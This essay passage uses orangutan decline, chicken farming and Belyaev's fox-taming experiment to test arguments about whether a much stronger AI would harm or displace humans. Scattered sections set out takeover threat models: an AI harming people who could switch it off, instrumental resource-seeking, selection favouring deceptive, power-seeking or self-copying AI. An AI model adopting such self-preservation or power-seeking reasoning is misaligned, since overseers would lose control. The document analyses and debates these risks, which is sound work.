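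Maria Voigt, Serge Wich and colleagues published the main study of Borneo in *Current Biology* in 2018. It pooled surveys by 38 organizations from 1999 to 2015, which recorded 36,555 nests, according to *Nearly 150,000 Bornean Orangutans Lost Since 1999, Cutting Population By Half* (Gibbens, 2018). The team combined the surveys with data on land use and other influences, and estimated that Borneo had lost about 148,500 orangutans in 16 years.

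The number of orangutans that remained is less certain. PBS's *Nearly 150,000 Bornean Orangutans Have Disappeared Since 1999, Halving Population* puts it at 150,000, but Wich told Bower that it was between 70,000 and roughly 100,000. If Wich is right, the population fell by at least 60 per cent rather than by half. Erik Meijaard, who also worked on the study, told the Taipei Times (2018) that estimates vary because nobody is sure how many orangutans live in plantations and burned forest.

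Only about 9 per cent of the missing orangutans came from land that people had completely cleared. Most disappeared from forest that was still standing, either intact or selectively logged. Declines were steepest on deforested land, at up to 75 per cent in one region, but few orangutans lived there to begin with. Suppose that a cleared area had 60 orangutans and lost 75 per cent of them, while a standing forest had 1,000 and lost 45 per cent. The cleared area would account for 45 of the 495 orangutans lost, or 9 per cent.

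Voigt's team inferred that killing caused much of the orangutan loss in standing forest. They had found no sign of a lethal disease like the Ebola that kills apes in Africa, and a large set of interviews had already recorded frequent killing. "We put one and one together," Voigt told Gibbens. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of hunting from those of clearing. Orangutans that lose their forest often wander into gardens and farms, where people may kill them, so nearby clearing probably led to some of the deaths in standing forest.

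The newest range-wide survey covers Sumatra instead of Borneo. Hadi and colleagues estimate that 11,694 Sumatran orangutans remain, a fall of 19.5 per cent between 2011 and 2023. Numbers kept falling even though annual forest loss was about a third lower in the second half of that period. Across the 11 populations studied, including the separate Tapanuli species, forest loss explained 76 per cent of the variation in how numbers changed. A few populations shrank much more than their forest loss predicted, which again points to killing.

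Mongabay's account of the survey highlights Rawa Tripa, a peat swamp that lost about half its forest, largely to oil palm, while its orangutans fell from 212 to an estimated 52. Hadi and colleagues could not get permission to survey Tripa, so the 52 comes from a model that predicts orangutan numbers from forest cover and other conditions. Because it is an estimate of the expected effect of clearing rather than a count of survivors, Tripa is a less clear case of harm from clearing alone than it appears. The 76 per cent may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

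In 2016, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) projected that habitat loss alone could cut Borneo's orangutan population from about 105,000 to 47,000 by 2025. Indonesia's forestry ministry is still preparing a replacement for the 2016 assessment, so the 47,000 remains a projection. Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026) reports that the IUCN still classed all three orangutan species as critically endangered in August 2026. In October, smoke from forest and peat fires was choking orangutans in Kalimantan, according to Hanung's *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk* (2026). At one protected site on Borneo, however, numbers rose from 115 to 167 in about a decade, according to The Star's *Orangutan population improving at Sungai Menyang Special Conservation Area, says WWF-Malaysia* (2026).

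### Why people kill orangutans

The best evidence on why people kill orangutans comes from *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans* (Davis, Mengersen and colleagues, 2013), which analysed interviews conducted in Kalimantan in 2008 and 2009. Of the 4,839 villagers who answered the question, 97 per cent said that they had never killed an orangutan. The team then looked at 143 people who had killed at least one, gave a reason and could reliably tell an orangutan from other primates. Of these, 56 per cent had killed for food, and 27 per cent described some kind of conflict, usually that the animal had frightened them or raided their crops. Most of the rest had killed orangutans for sport, for traditional medicine, to sell the meat or the young, or by accident while hunting something else.

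Scaling up from these answers, Davis and colleagues estimated that people in Kalimantan had killed between 44,170 and 66,570 orangutans within the respondents' hunting lifetimes. The figure is rough because it depends on what 143 people remembered and were willing to admit about a crime. It also covers several decades, so it can't be subtracted from the 148,500 orangutans that Voigt's team estimated were lost over 16 years.

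Massingham and colleagues returned to 79 villages about a decade later. In 24 of them, somebody reported that a villager had killed an orangutan there within the past ten years. The researchers did not ask people directly whether they had killed an orangutan and could not estimate a killing rate, but they found no clear sign that the killing had declined. Reports were about as common in villages with conservation projects as in villages without them.

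Hunting on Borneo is also older than large-scale clearing. *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* compares modern sightings with those of nineteenth-century collectors and suggests that hunting reduced orangutan numbers once people moved into the swamps to extract timber and other forest products. Genetic studies suggest that the population in the Malaysian state of Sabah fell by at least 90 per cent, most likely within the last century or two.

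One way to separate side effects from deliberate harm is to ask whether the people responsible would have been just as happy if no orangutan had lived there. An oil-palm company would have been, since it would have planted the same trees. A farmer who shoots an orangutan in a durian orchard means to kill it, but only because it is eating the fruit, and would have been happier if it had never been there. A hunter who wants meat would have been worse off. None of these people has to hate orangutans, so the killings are consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that harm doesn't require hatred. But because some of the killing is deliberate, the orangutans' decline is a poor example of a pure side effect.

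The hunter has no obvious counterpart in the case of AI. In *Its Favorite Things*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI would have little use for human bodies or labour. The farmer is a closer match. People who can switch an AI off or build a rival to it would be obstacles to it, much as a hungry ape is to a durian grower. An AI could harm people to prevent such interference well before it needed much of the land or energy they use.

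In the interviews, only about 3 per cent of villagers said they had ever killed an orangutan. Because the apes breed so slowly, that minority may have been enough to wipe out whole populations. Likewise, if there were many powerful AIs, good behaviour by most of them would not be enough to protect people from the rest.

### The same change across all mammals

Wild mammals as a whole have declined too. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild land and sea mammals together weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. According to the Weizmann Institute, where the research team is based, wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while humans and domesticated mammals weigh about 1.1 billion. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that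 the wild share of mammal biomass has fallen from around half to roughly 5 per cent.

People and their animals gained about 900 million tonnes over that period, and wild mammals lost about 140 million. Our World in Data notes that human activity greatly increased the total, so humans and livestock did not replace wild mammals one for one. A stronger party can therefore create far more than it takes and still leave the weaker one with much less than it had.

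Estimates of wild mammal biomass are contested. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues published a global estimate in 2023, and critics who scaled up from local population densities got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. The group replied in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that this method implies unreasonably large populations. Even if the critics were right, wild mammals would weigh far less than people and livestock, which total 1.1 billion tonnes. The larger problem is that the totals don't distinguish between causes of decline, since they combine whales that people hunted for oil and meat with animals whose habitat became farmland.

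### Whether an AI would need what people need

On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares compares people to ants that die when a skyscraper is built by people who have nothing against them. An AI could advance almost any goal further with more computers and more sunlight to power them, so it would keep building until there was no room for people. Very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

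The harm depends on how far the two parties' needs overlap. Orangutans and oil-palm growers both need warm, wet, low-lying land, and only one can have it. Selective loggers need less of what the apes need, and the apes do better in selectively logged forests. Voigt told NPR, in a story WGBH republished, that orangutans might survive even among plantations if enough forest remains and nobody kills them.

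An AI that ran on computers like today's would need electricity, metals, land and cooling, but not crops or fertile soil. It could put solar panels in deserts where few people live, and at a modest scale it might compete with humans less than oil palm competes with orangutans. At a very large scale, humans would be in a worse position than orangutans are. Humans breathe the same air as orangutans and tolerate similar temperatures, so even as they clear forests, they have their own reasons to keep the planet habitable for apes. Machines could run without oxygen, and an AI that relied on them would lose little if its industry made the air unbreathable or the climate too hot for farming.

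The argument therefore depends on how much an AI would want, as the ten-hectare example suggested. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, told Soares that people often decide they have enough, and that in the film *Her* the AIs leave. Soares replied that people who have had enough of one thing usually move on to another, and that most would ask for a great deal if a genie offered. He added that an AI with no ambition is possible but unprofitable, so companies train laziness out. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because an AI can work hard until a task is finished, as companies want, and then stop. On Borneo, clearing slowed while about half of Kalimantan still had forest, so even human demand for land had some limit there, whether set by prices, laws or something else.

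A different objection grants the AI unlimited wants and says that Earth is a tiny part of what it could have. Yudkowsky and Soares list it among the questions that their book addresses: "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" The arithmetic is striking. The Sun shines in all directions, and Earth intercepts only the light that falls on a disc of its own radius $R$, at a distance $d$ from the Sun:

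$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4 \pi d^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{6{,}371 \text{ km}}{149{,}600{,}000 \text{ km}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that captured all the rest would give up almost nothing by letting Earth keep its share.

An AI built on Earth would use nearby matter and sunlight first. It would start with the mines, power stations and factories that already exist here, and would need them to build anything that could leave. Until it had a large industry in space, Earth's resources would be nearly all it had. Growers in Borneo likewise cleared lowland forests, even though there was land elsewhere, because the land was available and suited their crop. Even later, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would put Earth in the dark unless it deliberately left a gap. Leaving one would mean giving up very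 little sunlight, but an AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to give up even that.

An AI that cared slightly about people would have a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, and that slight preference might be enough if the AI had to give up very little. The orangutans' experience is discouraging. Massingham and colleagues report that orangutans have attracted more than a billion dollars of conservation money in two decades, and most populations have kept shrinking. But a palm grower who leaves a forest standing can lose the whole income from that land, while an AI in space that left Earth its sunlight would lose less than a billionth of its energy. The "big universe" objection therefore has some force in the case of an AI that is already established in space and has even a faint regard for people. It has much less in the case of an AI that is still building its first industry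 on Earth, which would have to give up a large share of everything within reach to spare people's land and energy.

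## Chickens: more numerous and less free

Chickens, unlike the orangutans whose forests people clear, are very useful to humans, and there are now three or four of them for every person. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in 2025 that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you aren't the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". Humans have always been more intelligent than chickens, yet for most of their shared history chickens scratched about in the open, chose their own nests and raised their own chicks. Most chickens lost that freedom within the last hundred years, while their numbers grew enormously.

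### From rice fields to broiler sheds

The chicken's main ancestor is the red junglefowl, a forest bird of southern Asia. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's website *Gateway to poultry production and products* still dates the first domestic chickens to more than 8,000 years ago, but recent archaeology points to a much later date. *The biocultural origins and dispersal of domestic chickens* (Peters, Lebrasseur and colleagues, 2022) reassessed remains from more than 600 sites in 89 countries. The supposed early chickens of northern China were pheasants, and the key bones from the Indus Valley were either misidentified or too large. The oldest bones the team accepts come from Ban Non Wat in Thailand and date from about 1650 to 1250 BCE.

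Even at Ban Non Wat, the evidence for domestication is indirect. More than 95 per cent of the bird bones come from junglefowl or chickens, although people had many other birds to hunt. An unusually large share are from young birds. A few centuries later, people at the site were burying chickens in graves alongside pigs and dogs. Genetic studies estimate that the chicken's ancestors split from their closest wild relatives between 12,800 and 6,200 years ago, but this could have happened long before any of them lived with people. *Archaeological and molecular evidence for ancient chickens in Central Asia* (2024) calls the question of chicken domestication largely unresolved, though *Ancient DNA unravels the history of chickens in the Baltic Sea region* (2026) treats Ban Non Wat as the earliest clear case.

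Peters and colleagues suggest that the birds came to the people. Farmers who grew rice without irrigation cleared forest and left fields fallow, which created the thickets that junglefowl like, and their grain fed the birds all year. With plenty of food, hens could raise larger clutches, and cocks that tolerated neighbours did better than those that defended a territory.

For a long time, many people who kept chickens didn't eat them. Best, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Redefining the timing and circumstances of the chicken's introduction to Europe*, radiocarbon-dated 23 bones thought to be from early chickens. Eighteen were younger than their excavators had thought, and four came from birds that lived in the 1950s or later. Chickens reached Europe only in the first millennium BC. In Britain, people at first buried them whole, without butchering them, and one hen had a healed leg fracture,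 which could mean somebody looked after her. High status didn't keep chickens from being killed, and in Roman times worshippers at a temple in Gloucestershire sacrificed large numbers of cockerels to Mercury.

The modern meat chicken, or broiler, dates from the mid-twentieth century. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* (2026), breeders produced the first commercial hybrids by crossing the winning lines from "Chicken of Tomorrow", an American competition launched in 1945. *Sources, Transmission, and Control of Salmonella in Vertically Integrated Broiler Chicken Production* (2026) describes how American firms began to combine hatcheries, feed mills and processing plants under single ownership in the 1950s.

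FAO estimates that the world had over 33 billion chickens in 2020. *Global Poultry Feed Protein Sources* (Qadeer, 2026) adds FAO's national figures to get 14.8 billion for 2000 and 32.2 billion for 2024. The 2024 total may be several billion too high, because FAO's database lists mainland China, with about 5 billion chickens, both separately and within a larger entry for China. Another recent tally of FAO data comes to 27.6 billion.

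FAO also records that people slaughtered 76.3 billion chickens for meat in 2023. That is more than twice the living population, because most of these birds live for only a few weeks. Our World in Data (2025) puts the rate at nine chickens a year for every person, four times the 1961 rate. Chickens make up most of the 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Javanaud and Poore (2026) point out in *Defining a Farmed Animal* that these totals leave out about 7 billion male chicks that the egg industry kills each year. Males of laying breeds produce no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

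### How breeding changed the birds

The University of Alberta keeps two strains of meat chicken that have not been bred for faster growth, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. In a 2014 study, Zuidhof and colleagues raised 180 chicks of each strain alongside 180 chicks of the Ross 308, a commercial strain from 2005. All the chicks ate the same modern feed, so diet could not explain differences between the strains.

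| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per kg of weight gained (days 0–42) | Feed per kg of breast meat (days 22–56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 kg | 28.2 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 kg | 17.0 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 kg | 9.4 kg |

At eight weeks, the 2005 birds weighed 4.6 times as much as the 1957 birds, and they needed only a third as much feed for each kilogram of breast meat. The comparison slightly flatters the modern bird, because the 1957 birds wasted a lot of their feed. Weight at six weeks had risen by an average of 3.3 per cent a year, which adds up quickly over 48 years:

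$$1.033^{48} \approx 4.8$$

Breeders could work this fast because chickens have so many young. A hen can produce about 120 chicks a year and a cock nearly 1,000, according to the University of Alberta, so a breeder can keep the best few and discard the rest. A cow, by comparison, may have one calf a year. But selection for growth may be nearing its limit. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (2018) gives the slaughter age of a 2.2 kg broiler as 34 or 35 days and estimates that a bird growing at the biological limit would reach that weight only 1.2 days sooner.

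The modern broiler stands with its legs further apart and its head drawn back, probably to balance its large breast. All that muscle needs oxygen. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) reports that in susceptible birds, the blood vessels of the lungs can't take the extra flow, which overloads the right side of the heart. It also warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably leads to heart failure. Breeders have given broilers and their parents a powerful appetite, but farmers have to ration the parents' feed, leaving that appetite unsatisfied, because birds that ate freely would grow too heavy to breed well.

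Raising egg production required changing hens' behaviour. Commercial hens can lay more than 300 eggs a year, while indigenous village hens often lay only 40 to 60, according to the FAO. Village hens lay fewer partly because they go broody. Once a hen has a clutch, she stops laying, sits on the eggs for three weeks and then looks after the chicks. An egg farmer loses weeks of production each time, and an incubator can hatch the eggs without her. Breeders therefore favoured hens that seldom went broody, and many commercial hens now never do.

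Hens still have the urge to find a nest. Those in bare cages pace before they lay, and in experiments hens have pushed through heavy doors to reach a nest box. An incubator probably deprives a commercial hen of very little, since she no longer tries to sit on eggs, but a cage without a nest stops her doing something she still tries hard to do. Breeding can also change temperament, as it has in tame foxes. A stronger party can therefore end a conflict by changing what the weaker party wants. If we judged harm only by whether the hen gets what she wants, we would have to count the loss of broodiness as harmless.

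Commercial turkeys can hardly reproduce without people. Breeders have made the males so heavy and broad-breasted that they can't mate reliably, so workers collect semen and inseminate the females by hand. Turkeys are about 1 per cent of the world's poultry, according to FAO, or several hundred million birds. If people stopped inseminating them, the commercial strains would probably die out within a generation.

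### Gene copies and the bird's own aims

Jacob Cannell measures evolutionary success by the number of gene copies. Chickens are also very successful by this measure, and they outnumber humans, but few people would want to live as a caged hen.

A measure that looks further ahead is less flattering. The Swedish study of family size scored people by the further children that their living descendants could expect, weighted by relatedness. A broiler that will go to slaughter at six weeks can expect no young. If a hen has 120 chicks in a year and all of them are broilers, her score is

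$$120 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 0$$

which is what she would have scored with no chicks at all. Broiler genes survive from one decade to the next only through the small breeding flocks at the top of the industry, whose descendants stock all the farms below.

Some kinds of chicken have also multiplied more than others. FAO counts more than 1,600 chicken breeds and reports that chickens have by far the most breeds at risk of extinction of any bird. It also reports serious concern that commercial strains will replace local ones. Genes for fast growth have spread and displaced the alternatives, while genes that help a hen hatch her own eggs or escape a hawk are of little use to a company that keeps her indoors. So the gene variants that have succeeded are mainly those that suit farmers, and their success depends on people continuing to eat chicken.

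Chickens' large numbers are a kind of success, but they have not protected the birds' freedom to do what they try to do. Natural selection shaped hens to roam, nest and brood because hens that did so left more descendants. Under human control, the hens that leave descendants are the ones whose eggs or offspring sell, whether or not they ever roam or brood. A weaker party can therefore succeed by evolution's measure without getting what it wants. A stronger AI could likewise increase the human population to fifty billion while keeping people in conditions they hated. A prediction that humans would survive or even multiply under such an AI would therefore leave open whether they got anything they wanted.

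### The Darwinian honeymoon

In 2026, one author used chickens to question a common reason for optimism, that human living standards will keep improving because they have improved greatly over the past two centuries. The premise is that whatever is best at growing and spreading becomes more common. At first, the easiest way to grow is to enlist existing creatures and win their cooperation by giving them what they want. Later, better methods make their cooperation unnecessary, and nobody has a reason to go on satisfying them. The author calls the good years a "Darwinian honeymoon" and suggests that humans may be living in theirs.

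Chickens lived more freely while farmers depended on their natural behaviour. Households let their birds forage outside, which saved feed. Birds kept indoors without sunlight lacked vitamin D and developed weak legs, and crowded birds caught each other's diseases. In the twentieth century, farmers began adding vitamin D to feed. Vaccines and antibiotics let large flocks survive in crowded sheds, and machines made it practical to slaughter birds by the thousand. Farmers could then make more money by keeping the birds inside.

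The author took the historical figures from an AI model, and some of them are wrong. The author dates domestication to around seven thousand years ago, about twice the age of the bones at Ban Non Wat. The author also says chickens spread to Europe through Persia and the Middle East, whereas Peters and colleagues think they arrived mainly by sea, with Greek and Phoenician traders. Correcting these errors shortens the honeymoon but doesn't change the argument.

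The population figures are a bigger problem. The author compares perhaps tens of millions of wild junglefowl with a billion chickens in 1700 and concludes that numbers rose a hundredfold. Nobody counted either population, and FAO's records begin in 1961, so the hundredfold rise is a guess. The author also says that people first kept chickens largely for cockfighting and ate them only later. Best and colleagues support the claim that eating came later, but the burials they describe suggest that people valued the birds as exotic or sacred.

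The modern figures are more reliable. Broilers do go to slaughter at about six weeks, and the egg industry does kill billions of male chicks. The author's figure of 61 square inches for a caged hen is less than two thirds of an A4 sheet. But the author writes as though all laying hens live in such cages, although the European Union banned bare battery cages in 2012.

The good years were probably not as good as the argument suggests, either. The author estimates that about half of all chickens were surplus males that people killed within six months. The many young birds at Ban Non Wat suggest that early death was common from the start. Still, a short life foraging outdoors seems better than one in a crowded shed.

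The proposed mechanism is easier to check than the history, because both ways of keeping chickens still exist. Indigenous village birds find much of their own food, avoid predators and hatch their own eggs. According to FAO, they make up as much as 80 per cent of the poultry in some African and Asian countries. Once a family flock passes about 50 birds, its owners tend to keep it for sale and generally confine it. FAO describes these birds, which are usually commercial breeds or crosses, as "totally dependent on their owners". Both groups of owners are human, so a gap in intelligence can't explain why one group's chickens roam and the other's don't. The owners' ability to provide substitutes for the birds' own behaviour does seem to matter, as does the market, since someone who sells chickens for a living has more to gain from confining them.

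Technology made it possible to confine chickens, and people adopted confinement because it made chicken cheap. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a slower-growing bird, bred for better welfare and slaughtered at 56 days, would need 27 per cent more feed energy than a standard broiler. Feed accounts for about two thirds of the cost of producing chicken, so the slower bird would cost roughly 18 per cent more, plus the cost of three extra weeks in the shed. Plenty of people in rich countries dislike factory farming and could afford the difference, but most of the chicken they buy is still the fast-growing kind. This weakens the hope that an AI with a slight regard for people would treat them well whenever that required only a fairly small sacrifice. But 18 per cent is a far larger sacrifice than an AI established in space would make by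 leaving Earth its sunlight.

The main objection the author considers is that humans are much more powerful and competent than chickens ever were. Chickens didn't invent the incubator, and they couldn't have stopped anyone from using it. The author accepts this but still thinks competition will displace humans by default, unless something unprecedented stops it, such as AI that permanently shares human aims or a single stable world authority. The author adds that more power doesn't guarantee better lives. Farming made the people at the top more powerful, yet experts tend to think it made life worse overall at first.

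The strength of the counterargument depends on where human power comes from. People have some power because companies need workers and governments need soldiers and taxpayers, much as farmers once needed hens to sit on eggs and horses to pull ploughs. Machines that replaced people in all these roles would remove that source of power. People also have laws, property and votes, which chickens never had, and they can decide which machines to build and whether to switch them on. Those advantages could outlast the need for human labour, but only if people kept enough control to enforce them.

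Chickens are also an unusually favourable example for the honeymoon argument, because farmers can get the meat and eggs they want from a miserable bird. Dog owners, by contrast, want company, and modern technology has brought most dogs vaccines and visits to the vet, although breeders have also produced pugs that struggle to breathe. An AI that valued human company might likewise have reason to keep people healthy, but it might still breed or alter them to suit its own tastes.

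## Foxes bred to be tame

Egg farmers bred broodiness out of hens because it interrupted laying. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to use breeding to change how an animal feels about people. At the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, he began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox farmed for fur, choosing parents by how they reacted to humans. Lyudmila Trut ran the work with him and led it after he died in 1985. Ordinary farm foxes generally fear people or try to bite them, but most foxes in the selected line came to whimper for human attention.

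This case both supports and weakens the precedent argument. The foxes stopped resisting people because people changed what the foxes wanted, and a stronger AI might do something similar to humans. But people also choose which AI systems to build and copy, much as Belyaev chose which foxes to breed, so some writers think the foxes correspond to AI rather than to humans.

### Three lines of foxes

Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms, according to *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019). The geneticists who later sequenced the foxes' DNA put the number of founders at 198. In the first test, somebody put a gloved hand into the cage and watched how the fox reacted. Most foxes showed fear, aggression or both, but a few were calmer and came to investigate. *Human Social Evolution* reports that the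 team selected roughly the tamest 10 per cent of each generation.

By the sixth generation, some pups were so friendly that the team had to add a new top category, the "domesticated elite". These foxes began sniffing and licking the experimenters like dogs before they were a month old. Trut recalls in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that they made up only 2 per cent of the sixth generation. *Domesticated red fox* (2020) reproduces the team's later figures of 18 per cent by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth. By the thirtieth, the share was 70 to 80 per cent.

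These percentages give a rough idea of how fast the average fox changed. Suppose tameness follows a bell curve and a fox counts as elite above a fixed point on it. For the elite share to rise from 2 to 18 per cent, the average fox has to move up by about 1.14 standard deviations. That took four generations, at about 0.28 standard deviations per generation. Over the next twenty generations, the average rose by only 0.08 per generation. Even weakly heritable tameness could produce the early pace. Parents from the top tenth of a bell curve are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so by the breeder's equation a heritability of about 0.16 would be enough.

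In the late 1960s, the institute began a second line from about 150 farm foxes, breeding the most aggressive. It also kept a third line without selecting for behaviour. All three lived on the same farm, so life in captivity can't explain why they behave differently. Belyaev and Trut also transplanted fetuses to test whether the differences were genetic, and later crossbreeding confirmed that genes contribute strongly.

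The modern test lasts four minutes, according to the University of Illinois. A handler stands near the cage for a minute, holds the door open for another, reaches towards the fox for a third, then closes the door and stands there for a fourth. The tamest foxes are still clamouring for attention in the last minute.

In 2018, Anna Kukekova and her colleagues published the red fox genome and compared ten foxes from each line. They found 103 regions where one line had lost much of its genetic variety or two lines had become very different genetically. Thirty of these overlapped with regions that earlier crosses had linked to behaviour, far more than expected by chance. The team then looked closely at SorCS1, a gene that helps move receptors to the junctions between nerve cells. One version made up 61 per cent of the copies in the tame line and did not appear in the aggressive line.

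To test whether that version affected behaviour, they studied foxes with both tame and aggressive grandparents. Foxes with two copies of the tame version were more likely to keep seeking attention after an interaction than those with two copies of a version common in the aggressive line. But this region of the genome explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in that behaviour, and Kukekova told the University of Illinois that "tameness isn't associated with a single gene". Many of the regions that differ between the lines still vary within them, even after 50 generations.

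*Fear and Foxes* reports that tame foxes also have less of the hormone ACTH in their blood. ACTH prompts the body to release stress hormones, so the tame foxes are probably calmer and not just holding still out of fear.

### What the foxes' history changes

Lord and colleagues traced the foxes in the experiment to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Yet people often describe the experiment as turning wild animals into pets in ten generations, as the title of the Scientific American article does. Most wild foxes wouldn't breed in captivity, and females often ate their young, so the foxes that left descendants on these farms were already unusual. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, who promoted the fur trade, holding a farmed fox in his arms. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry.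 Geneticists later examined the maternal DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment and found Canadian ancestry in all of them.

Lord and colleagues mainly criticize the "domestication syndrome", the theory that selecting for tameness also produces white patches, floppy ears and other physical changes. They point out that several of these traits had already appeared in Canada. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their criteria for the syndrome too restrictive.

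The change in behaviour survives this criticism. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes have heritable differences in social development. Both the tame and aggressive lines came from farm stock, so Canadian ancestry can't explain why their behaviour changed in opposite directions. Chance can make a trait common in populations this small, but it is unlikely to have moved both lines in the directions the breeders wanted.

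The history does change the explanation for the speed, because Belyaev was amplifying friendliness that some of the foxes already had. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up. Breeders can greatly change a tendency that already varies in their stock, but they can't count on every species having one.

### Changing the target instead of the outcome

An ordinary farm fox at the back of its cage is plainly in conflict with the person reaching in, because it wants distance and can't have it. When the same person reaches towards an elite fox, the fox is getting the contact it wants.

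Belyaev changed what the foxes preferred while leaving the outcome the same. Suppose that a handler can stand at eight distances from a fox and chooses the closest. This is the worst of the eight for a fearful fox, so the fox scores $\log_2(8/8)$ = 0 bits. It is the best for a tame fox, which scores $\log_2(8/1)$ = 3 bits even though it has no more control over where the handler stands than the fearful fox does.

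The breeders chose which foxes had young, and fearfulness became rare because fearful foxes left few descendants in that line. No individual fox had to be persuaded to be less afraid. Whether this harmed the foxes depends on whose wants count. Today's tame foxes are presumably better off around people than frightened ones would be. But their ancestors wanted to be left alone, and by that measure they lost almost completely. Someone who saw only the tame line would find no sign that there had been a conflict.

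If people lived happily alongside a much stronger AI, it might have served their original aims or changed those aims, so their contentment wouldn't prove that the original aims had prevailed. Changing people's aims by breeding would be slow, since ten human generations take at least 250 years. But people's wants also change within a lifetime through upbringing, persuasion and habit, so an AI could alter them without controlling who had children. Parents and teachers also change what people want, and most of us don't regard that as a defeat. The foxes are a more worrying model because Belyaev chose their new wants for his own purposes.

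The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that humans would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote this prediction and argue that so far the reverse is true.

### AI as the domesticated party

Boudry and Friederich are answering Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI. Natural selection needs only variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. AI meets all three conditions, because systems differ, developers base new systems on old ones, and some systems spread more widely than others. Hendrycks concludes that the AIs best at preserving themselves and gaining power will take over, much as selfish behaviour spread among animals.

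Dog breeding meets the same three conditions, as Boudry and Friederich point out, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs. An aggressive dog may be good at looking after itself, but its owner may kill it or stop it from breeding. Selfishness and a hunger for dominance tend to win when selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses the winners with a purpose in mind. AI developers do choose with a purpose, and GPT-5 didn't come from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild.

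Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, makes a similar point about a common comparison between AI and chimpanzees. He argues that training repeatedly adjusts a model towards behaviour the trainers reward, which looks much more like selective breeding than like bringing a wild chimpanzee home. His main aim is to show how easily people can pick an analogy that suits them. One reader replied that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and that each took a long time. The river otters are a small example of this point.

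The fox experiment supports Boudry and Friederich's point that selection by people can overcome an animal's inclination to flee or bite. But it also shows that controlling a population's reproduction, which is how they define domestication, isn't enough to make it tame unless people select for tameness. By their definition, the stock the founding foxes came from had been domesticated for about half a century, yet most of the foxes were still fearful or aggressive. The aggressive line shows that people can use the same control to breed for aggression. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", and that an army might select AI systems for being lethal.

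Hendrycks replies that competition will determine which AIs people adopt. A company or government that hands more decisions to a ruthless AI may beat rivals that hold back, so even people who would prefer a tame system may adopt one that is, in his words, "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow[s] weak moral constraints". Boudry and Friederich counter that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines, regulators impose standards, and the security failure behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am.

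The comparison is encouraging, but a plane crash is public and the airline usually pays for it. An AI system that misleads its users may be more profitable than an honest one until someone notices. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to list the ways it can fail. Competition may therefore favour tame AI where customers can recognize tameness and care about it, but favour it much less elsewhere.

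Boudry and Friederich also explicitly set aside instrumental convergence, which could lead an AI to seek power even if nothing in its history resembled blind selection. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that began to copy themselves without supervision would have "gone feral" and could be extremely dangerous.

### When human selection favours helpful AI

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model of how well people must choose for helpful AI to spread. Its basic unit is a lineage, a family of AI copies that share the same weights and infrastructure. In every cycle of training and deployment, each copy either provides a service to people, which uses a fraction $c$ of the resources it could have put into making more copies, or puts all its resources into copying itself. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second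 self-directed.

Most cycles are normal, but with probability $p$ a shock such as a hardware failure or a coordinated shutdown hits the whole lineage at once. After a shock, the number of copies that come back depends partly on people, who restore an aligned copy with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1 - s$.

This makes service to people a kind of insurance. Suppose that people never misjudge a copy ($s = 1$) and that the AI can't restore itself. A lineage that spends everything on copying grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A lineage that always serves people survives the shocks but can fall far behind in normal cycles. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

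$$p \log(f h) + (1-p) \log\big(m(1 - fc)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the share of copies that serve people, $h$ is the number of copies that people restore for each aligned one after a shock, and $m$ is the number of copies that a self-directed one makes in a normal cycle. Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives

$$f = \frac{p}{c}$$

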